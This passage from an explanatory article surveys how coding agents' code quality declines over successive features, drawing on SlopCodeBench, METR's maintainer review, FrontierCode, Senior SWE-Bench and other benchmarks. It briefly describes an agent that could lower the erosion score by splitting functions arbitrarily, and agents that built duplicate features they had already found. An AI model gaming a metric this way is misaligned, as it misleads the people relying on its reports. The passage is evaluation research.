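The fourth checkpoint adds automatic corrections and rules that select a kind of code element, such as every string. The tool then has to handle corrections that overlap. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has put all its language-specific code in one place can add the three languages there, but one that has scattered checks for Python, JavaScript and C++ through the program has to find and extend them all.

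This is Parnas's rule about hiding decisions that are likely to change, and it has the weakness he conceded. An agent at the first checkpoint cannot know that five more languages are coming, so a simple Python-only tool is a reasonable start. It matters more whether the agent reorganises the code once the need becomes clear.

In the solution that the researchers print, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with separate branches for each kind of rule. *slop code bench*, the benchmark's original announcement, describes early runs with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and GPT-5.2. Almost every agent passed the first two checkpoints, but none passed another once the task required structural search.

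### Two measures of decline

The researchers wanted to detect the habit of adding each new feature to a function that is already complicated. They first give every function a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) and its number of lines:

$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines}}$$

The square root reduces the influence of length, so that a long but simple function does not dominate. Structural erosion is then the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

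$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose the online shop has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format a price | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculate tax | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Check out | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only the checkout function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72/118, or 0.61. The owner then asks for several delivery options. If the agent adds them to the checkout function and that function grows to 100 lines with a complexity of 20, its mass rises to 200 and erosion rises to 200/246, or 0.81. If the agent instead writes a separate delivery function of 49 lines with a complexity of 8, the new function has a mass of 56 and erosion falls to 72/174, or 0.41.

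The example also shows how an agent could improve its score without improving the program. It could split the original checkout function at an arbitrary point into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall to zero, but a programmer would still have to read both functions to understand the checkout.

Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote a version of the code-search tool with a function that checked whether a piece of code was a fixed value, such as a number or text. The function called itself six times, once for each kind of value, when a simple lookup would have been enough. The researchers based the patterns on code they had seen, recommended practice and complaints on social media, so the measure partly reflects taste.

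### Results from spring 2026

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the rise in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

The mean cost of model usage per checkpoint grew 2.2-fold from the first checkpoint to the last. The best model, GPT-5.5, fully solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

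Claude Opus 4.7's work on a problem called "forge", a command-line program for managing computing resources, shows how a function can become too large and complex. At the first checkpoint, the program's main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard tool to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had grown about 18-fold.

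Along the way, the agent had dropped the standard tool and written its own loop. Users can type an option in two ways, for example `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. The loop had a separate branch for each way of typing each of seven options, making 14 nearly identical branches. Rewording the error message for a missing value now requires edits in seven places. A single helper function could have handled all seven options.

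To find out what is normal, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
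| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Most human projects also became more verbose, but by much less at each step. Popularity made almost no difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with under 100 stars and 0.37 in projects with over 10,000.

The gap in levels is large, but the comparison of how fast they rise is weaker. A step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a human project is the interval between two sampled commits, which may contain years of work or one small correction. The human projects also include programs of up to two million lines. Growth in one function raised erosion by 0.2 in the three-function shop, but the same growth would barely change erosion in a program with 3,000 functions. For a fairer comparison, people would have to build the same 36 programs from the same specifications, which nobody has done.

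High verbosity also does not always mean bad design. Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average. It implements each family of models separately, repeating much of the code.

### Asking for better code

The standard prompt asked only for a working program, so the researchers also tried two others with three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to keep the code clean, group related functions into files, and avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The table gives averages over all checkpoints.

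| Model | Prompt | Fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
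| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt brought the average erosion of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below the human average of 0.34. Such a large effect from a few lines of text suggests that much of the gap between agents and people comes from what the agents were asked to do. But the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 fully solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt instead of 29.

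The prompts mostly improved the programs' starting quality but didn't stop the decline. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it began with. The anti-slop prompt's wording may have contributed to the decline, because from the second checkpoint on it told the agent to "Focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages reorganising old code. But quality also declined with the plan-first prompt, which included refactoring at every checkpoint. Neither prompt set aside a session purely for cleaning up, as a careful team might between features.

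Orlanski said in the interview that models would not delete code unless they had no other choice. He also described a problem in which the agent writes a calculation at the first checkpoint and is told to reuse it at the fifth. Models often rewrote the calculation instead and got it wrong.

### Newer models

By November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page included several newer models. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much a model reasons before and between its actions.

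| Model | Effort | Fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.754 | 0.363 | $2.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
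| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.760 | 0.481 | $2.17 |

GPT-6 Astra fully solved the highest share of checkpoints, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is 32 checkpoints to 29, which could be chance. Its verbosity of 0.158 is below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion of 0.559 is well above the human figure of 0.34 and also above GPT-5.5's. The best new models have become much less wordy since the spring, but they still put most of a program's complexity into a few large functions.

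Higher effort settings produced better-structured code. Erosion was 0.14 lower at extra-high than at medium for GPT-6 Astra, and about 0.2 lower for Claude Opus 5.5. But extra-high cost three to four times as much, and Opus 5.5 fully solved slightly fewer checkpoints with it. An owner who chooses medium saves money on each feature but gets more eroded code, which may be harder to change later.

The leaderboard does not label the prompt used in each run, so some rows are easy to misread. GPT-5.4 appears three times at the same effort, with erosion of 0.280, 0.394 and 0.509, which match the article's anti-slop, plan-first and standard runs. GPT-5.3 Codex and MiniMax M2.7 also have rows that match special-prompt runs. GPT-6 Astra's 0.559 is better compared with GPT-5.4's standard 0.509 than with its 0.280, because the larger gap may come from the prompt rather than from a decline in OpenAI's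 models.

The verbosity scores also need some caution. The page defines verbosity to include every line that matches a wasteful pattern, yet it lists 82.6% of the lines in GPT-6 Astra's code as matching and a total verbosity of only 15.8%, so at least one of these columns does not match its label. An earlier version of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI gave GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.269, whereas the page now gives 0.319. The page also lists 341 patterns, while the article describes 137. If the newer models' scores use the longer list, the human average would need to be recalculated with it too.

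More fundamentally, the leaderboard gives only averages over all checkpoints, so it does not show whether erosion and verbosity still rise from the first checkpoint to the last, which was the main finding in the spring. The leaderboard also has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which appear on Snorkel AI's lists for other benchmarks.

### Why so few checkpoints count as solved

The score of 16.3% is low partly because the count is deliberately strict. To solve a checkpoint fully, the program must pass all the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Suppose the code-search tool counts columns from 0 at the first checkpoint, although the specification says to count from 1. Unless the agent notices, the tool fails the column tests at all five checkpoints, even if every later feature works. A real user who noticed would report the fault, and the agent could probably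 fix it within minutes.

The researchers therefore also report two more lenient counts. GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 31.6% of checkpoints, whether or not it passed the old ones. It passed the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly mentions or shows, at 69.4% of checkpoints. A vibe coder who tries only the main features would see a success rate closer to the second figure. The researchers also discarded candidate problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, so the remaining problems are harder than a random selection would be.

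In the spring results, the share of checkpoints at which agents passed all the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The fall could be due to the agents' own badly designed code or to harder tasks at later checkpoints, and these lenient counts do not separate the two. Separating them would require giving an agent the same late checkpoint twice, once with its own code and once with a well-designed program that does the same thing.

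### Does erosion raise the cost of change?

Erosion and verbosity stand in for change cost without measuring it. The article's appendix tests the connection by correlating several measures of the code with the cost of the next checkpoint (a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one):

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with cost of next checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Number of lines | 0.502 |
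| Complexity of the most complex function | 0.356 |
| Average complexity | 0.218 |
| Erosion | 0.167 |
| Density of wasteful patterns | 0.151 |
| Share of duplicated lines | 0.114 |

Erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost, and the number of lines for about 25%. Erosion was also almost uncorrelated with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint (−0.018). The article does not say whether these figures are adjusted for the models' very different prices, which could hide a stronger connection. As they stand, the figures suggest that an agent's next change costs more mainly because the program is bigger. Trivedi and Schmitt likewise found that large differences in static-analysis warnings had only a modest effect on an agent's costs.

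The 2.2-fold rise in cost is the benchmark's closest equivalent to the growth rate in the break-even model. The average problem has 5.4 checkpoints, so the rise averages about 19% over each of the 4.4 steps between them. For the AI route, the model uses an assumed rate of 3% per feature. But the checkpoints vary in size, and a program that starts from nothing grows very quickly at first, so the 19% rate is unlikely to continue for 50 features. The model also requires a matching figure for human programmers, which the benchmark does not provide.

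Orlanski said that technical debt is very difficult to measure, partly because measuring it requires a large codebase. He argued that erosion can capture some of it, because a program with most of its branches in one big function is harder to debug. But a 240-line function may be less of a problem for an agent than for a person, because an agent can read it all in seconds. If people have to take over the program later, erosion may matter more than these correlations suggest, but the benchmark did not test people.

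### EvoClaw and SWE-CI

Two other benchmarks follow agents through many changes to existing, human-written projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called *EvoClaw*, divides the recent history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development. Agents attempted the milestones in order, building on their own earlier changes. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, they also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the original developers' code.

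Models scored above 80% when milestones were tested separately, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 38.0% when it had to build on its own work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both settings, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

The scoring does make the drop look steeper, because it compares the number of new tests an agent passes with the number of old tests it breaks. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 100 old tests, or 1.6% of them, would score only 26%. An unrepaired fault can also count against the agent again at later milestones, much as in SlopCodeBench's strict count.

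Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while regressions accumulated. The agents' earlier work therefore caused trouble mostly through these faults rather than through poor design. The effort per milestone supports this reading. In the first half of the sequence, agents typically needed fewer turns (rounds of action) than when they started afresh on the developers' code, with a median ratio of about 0.83, because they already knew the project. Effort rose later as they spent more time debugging, and near the end some gave up while others kept editing without progress.

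*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from Python projects, an average of 233 days of development apart. One agent checks which of the later version's tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent edits the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

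Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, though two Claude Opus models managed more than half. The instructions forbade the agents to run tests, which coding agents normally do to check their work, so they would probably cause fewer lasting regressions in ordinary use. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026.

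Chen and colleagues also compared the code from solved tasks with what the projects' developers had written. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, a composite score that includes cyclomatic complexity, even though they changed fewer lines. The researchers take this as a sign that the developers' extra lines improved the code's structure. Some of those lines may instead have served purposes that no test checked, since the developers were running a project for months and the agents were only trying to pass its tests.

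## Would a project's maintainers accept the code?

SlopCodeBench and similar benchmarks score code using tests and measures of complexity. An open-source project's maintainers also consider whether they want to look after it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written code.

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and an automated grader runs tests to check it. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would merge each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4,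 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files, but nobody improved the agents' code.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. In the main analysis, it counted AI patches that failed the tests as rejected without sending them for review.

### Adjusting for disagreement

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one of them had already been good enough for its project. METR treated this as the highest rate that a set of good patches could expect, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is

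$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50$$

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all the AI patches, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also depends on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the gap between passing the tests and being accepted would be about 16 points, so chance in the human sample alone is unlikely to explain it.

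The maintainers rejected many human patches that were nearly good enough to merge, and they judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way there. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success. The AI patches still scored about half as high as they did on the tests, so minor objections do not explain most of the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

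The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

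METR also estimated that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This finding is weak because the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, shrinks to 4.1 points among models that were the best available when released, and reverses for scikit-learn.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The study therefore compared agents' first drafts with people's finished work. In the agents' favour, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is far behind the models of December 2026.

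### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards as rules

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow, and METR would have to recruit them again to update its results. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards so that software could check each new model's code against them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of this benchmark, from June 2026. More than 20 developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short request and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the other requirements.

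For each task, the maintainer wrote a list of criteria and marked some as blocking, meaning that a patch had to meet them to be merged. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets. If five of ten attempts pass every blocking criterion and those five average 90%, the overall score is 45%. A model's score is therefore usually a little lower than the share of its patches that pass every blocking criterion.

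Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail. Suppose an agent corrects the tax rate on the online shop's refund form and adds a test that the tax on a free item is zero. That test passes both before and after the correction, so it would not catch the fault if it came back. Scope checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add, which penalises needless rewriting. A language model checks style and design by applying the maintainer's criteria to the patch.

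In one task from jsonschema, a C++ program, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero.

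Parnas's rule of information hiding is meant to prevent this fault, in which code outside the function relies on a decision that belongs inside it. The agent could probably correct the fault after one comment from a reviewer, and another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed it later. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore mean anything from a broken program to a few lines that need rewriting.

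### Scores before and after the rules changed

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 34.3%, on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, which Cognition calls Main. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it covers.

Version 1.1 also has a Main set of 100 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the agent looked up a source that contained the solution. Several developers' newer models scored higher on this version than their older ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports an increase from 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 42.0% for Cognition's own SWE-1.7 to 50.0% for SWE-2.

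Cognition made the benchmark harder in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and that their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. Eight models have scores on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
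| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Every score fell because the benchmark changed, so scores on version 2.0 cannot be compared with scores on earlier versions. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. That is 3.6 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2.0, but lower than the 54.6% Opus 5.5 scored on version 1.1.

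The gap between the best and worst of the eight models also grew, from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 points on version 2.0. Part of the reason may be that version 2.0 puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should infer without being told. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. In the online shop, an agent that corrected the tax rate in the checkout but left the old rate in the refund form would fail such a criterion.

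Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells both an agent and access to its own models. It also keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. But the version 2.0 results were unfavourable to Cognition's own model. In September, Cognition had advertised SWE-2 as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. A month later, it published a score for SWE-2 on version 2.0 that was barely half of Opus 5.5's.

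Merged human code might also fall short of 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases the merged code had missed. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the project's own code. A score of 49.1% therefore does not mean that the model is half as good as a typical human contributor.

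### Working code and code that fits the project

A single FrontierCode score does not show how many patches worked but failed on quality. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports the two separately. Its 100 tasks come from pull requests to 12 open-source projects, mostly by engineers with at least 100 commits in the project. The "basic" rate is the share of attempts that pass all the tests of behaviour. The "tasteful" rate is the share that also pass four checks on quality, including whether the patch is bloated and whether it follows the project's practices. These were some of the results in late November 2026:

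| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working patches that were also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

The last column is the closest equivalent to METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. Newer models do better than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but over a third of the best model's working patches still fail a quality check. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest share in the table, so later models have improved mostly by solving more tasks.

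In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the patches against an expert's solution, and no maintainer reads them. Snorkel AI first calibrated the pass mark against human reviewers, but it is low. The lead researcher, Henry Ehrenberg, compared it to anything better than a D on a scale from A to F. A good patch could still fail if its approach differs from the expert's and the judges miss its merits.

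The requests are deliberately vague, like messages from a colleague. To keep the grading fair, the benchmark tests only three kinds of requirement: behaviour that the request describes, practices that the rest of the codebase depends on, and precautions that no competent engineer would dispute. For example, an agent may choose its own name for a new folder, but it may not add a second login system for one part of the program.

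Each task also has a version with hints that don't give away the solution. Ehrenberg said in July that agents had never produced a tasteful solution to about half of the tasks, but had solved all but about five of the hinted versions. This suggests that the agents could usually write the code once they had some guidance on what was needed. In ordinary work, that guidance would come from an experienced engineer.

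Experienced engineers also miss things. One task asks for a feature that a contributor to the benchmark had added to Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The feature lets a test have several steps, each with its own setup. He had not thought to check that each setup had worked before the step began, and Harbor's maintainer noticed the omission during review. The agents had no such reviewer, and none of the attempts that Snorkel AI counted produced a tasteful solution.

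Scores from different dates are not comparable here either. The same model, Claude Fable 5, had a tasteful rate of 29.1% in July and 34.7% on the November leaderboard.

### Requests that an engineer would question

Sometimes an experienced engineer's best contribution is to advise against writing the code. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make this judgement, using 60 tasks written by senior engineers, 38 of them set in private company codebases. L7 is a common job grade for a staff engineer, who is expected to decide what to build as well as how to build it. The grader reads the agent's code, its final report and a record of its work.

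In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had found the code for this while working. Accepting the change would have given the project two systems for one feature. A staff engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

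Such a patch could pass any test that checks whether donations split correctly. Ma and colleagues saw the same behavior on a smaller scale when agents rewrote functions they had already opened.

An attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's most important criteria, about six on average. In November, the highest pass rates were 52.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was 33.9%. The margin of error for the leading models is 7 to 13 percentage points, so their order is uncertain, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be chance.

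These rates probably understate how well agents handle everyday requests, because every task centres on something that a leading model had got wrong. The agents also could not ask a question and then continue, as an engineer would. No staff engineers attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often people would meet its standard.

Heiner and colleagues checked how far engineers agree on the grading. On five tasks, a second engineer gave the same verdict as the first on 85% of the individual criteria. Agreement might have been lower without shared information, because both engineers could see the verdict of three AI graders whenever those graders were unanimous. If two engineers had an independent 85% chance of agreeing on each of six criteria, they would agree on all six only 38% of the time ($0.85^6 \approx 0.38$). They would agree more often on whether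 the attempt had failed overall, since missing any one criterion is enough. The two engineers in the study also agreed on which of two attempts was better in 14 of 15 pairs.

That pattern fits METR's result, in which maintainers rejected a third of the human patches but thought most of them were nearly ready. Experts seem to agree fairly well on which code is better, but less well on how good it must be to be accepted. The benchmarks are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what percentage of an agent's work a particular team would accept.

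### Designing something for others to build on

A maintainer who accepts a patch approves one addition to a design that people have already worked out. The human-written patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. A series of acceptable patches can still make a program worse. If the shop's owner asks for one delivery option at a time, a reviewer might reasonably accept each new branch in the checkout function and see only after the tenth that delivery needed its own module.

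*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing design itself. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, so its design affects how easy those programs are to write. In the paper's benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, an agent receives a list of what a library must do and two or three examples of its use, but chooses the structure and functions itself. Three other, less capable agents then write programs with the finished library. The benchmark includes 15 libraries to design, in four programming languages, and 242 programs to write with them.

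The researchers judge a library only by those programs. Each program's score is

$$\text{score} = (\text{share of tests passed})^2 \times \text{simplicity}$$

Simplicity compares the program's length and complexity with those of an expert's version that uses an established human-written library. A program that matches the expert's on every measure has a simplicity of 1, and one that is twice as long and complex has 0.5. A program that passes 80% of its tests and is as simple as the expert's scores 0.64. The researchers multiply the average score by 100.

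| Library designed by | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 |
| People (the established library) | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.5 | 85.2% | 51.6 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 |

In late November, Snorkel AI still listed Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the top three. The libraries barely changed how many tests the programs passed. Good libraries made the programs simpler, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's made them longer or more complex than they were with no library.

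On this measure, the best agent designed slightly better libraries than people had. This is the strongest evidence for agents' design judgement, but it has two weaknesses. First, the agents designing the libraries saw examples from the programs used for scoring, while the people who wrote the existing libraries had never seen any of them. Second, on 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the established library. For a Rust library that reads command-line options, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 copied the design of clap, which most Rust programmers would know. They had no internet access, so they must have remembered it from training. Reusing a proven design is often good judgement, but a company's invoicing system may have no well-known design to copy.

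Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than the expert's version. In 64% of cases, the main cause of the extra code was that the agent's library had a nearly suitable function that was too rigid or awkward to use. Only 14% were due to a missing function. The agents tended to build exactly what the specification named. Of 33 libraries for command-line options, 24 had no easy way to let users shorten an option, such as typing `--verb` for `--verbose`, although the instructions had asked for everything that users would reasonably expect. The agents fell short of Parnas's advice to guess which changes were likely and prepare for them.

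Better instructions helped a little. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to start each design by sketching programs that would use the library, to include working examples, and to have other agents try it out. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, and the cost of designing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24. Its libraries also shared fewer function names with the established ones (13.4% instead of 19.4%), so the improvement did not come from copying them more closely. The researchers did not then ask the agents to change the libraries, so it is unknown whether the designs could cope with unforeseen requirements.

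## Large programs written or rewritten by agents

In 2026, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of programs that agents had written almost entirely, ranging from 100,000 to a million lines. Both companies sell the agents, and neither measured change cost, but the accounts describe what went wrong as the programs grew and what the engineers did about it. They also help test the argument that technical debt doesn't matter if agents can rewrite a program cheaply, because its owner could throw away entangled code instead of keeping it maintainable.

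### Claude's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each agent worked in an endless loop of sessions. It began each session with no memory of earlier ones, claimed a task by writing a text file, made its change, merged it with the other agents' work and deleted the file. Nobody assigned the tasks, so agents usually took the next obvious problem.

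After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler in Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux system for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. He specified a few parts of the design and otherwise left the code to the agents. This is close to vibe coding, but with far better tests than most vibe coders have.

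Carlini put most of his effort into those tests. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He therefore wrote a test that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed down the source. Each agent could then work on faults in different files.

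He also assigned agents to maintenance. One merged duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Another criticised the design from the perspective of an experienced Rust programmer and restructured the code.

Even so, near the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini responded with automatic tests on every commit and stricter enforcement, so that new commits couldn't break working code. He mentions the same problem again when explaining why he failed to remove some of the compiler's limitations, despite trying hard. He doesn't make clear how much the stricter checks had helped by then, and he doesn't count the regressions. It is also unclear whether the code's structure caused them or whether Opus 4.6 would have struggled with any compiler of that size.

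One limitation was that Claude's compiler produced too much code for a small part of Linux that runs when certain computers start up. This part has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the compiler could translate it correctly, but the result took up more than 60. The agents worked around this by using GCC for that part. Claude's compiler also produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all its optimisations turned off.

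Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner concluded that the design and long-term care of software matter more as AI automates coding.

Carlini used the compiler project as a benchmark for successive Claude models and did not plan to maintain the compiler as a product. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. If a stronger model starts from scratch, technical debt in the previous version does not matter. Starting over works here because C already has test suites and another compiler to check against, and because nobody depended on the old version.

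### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

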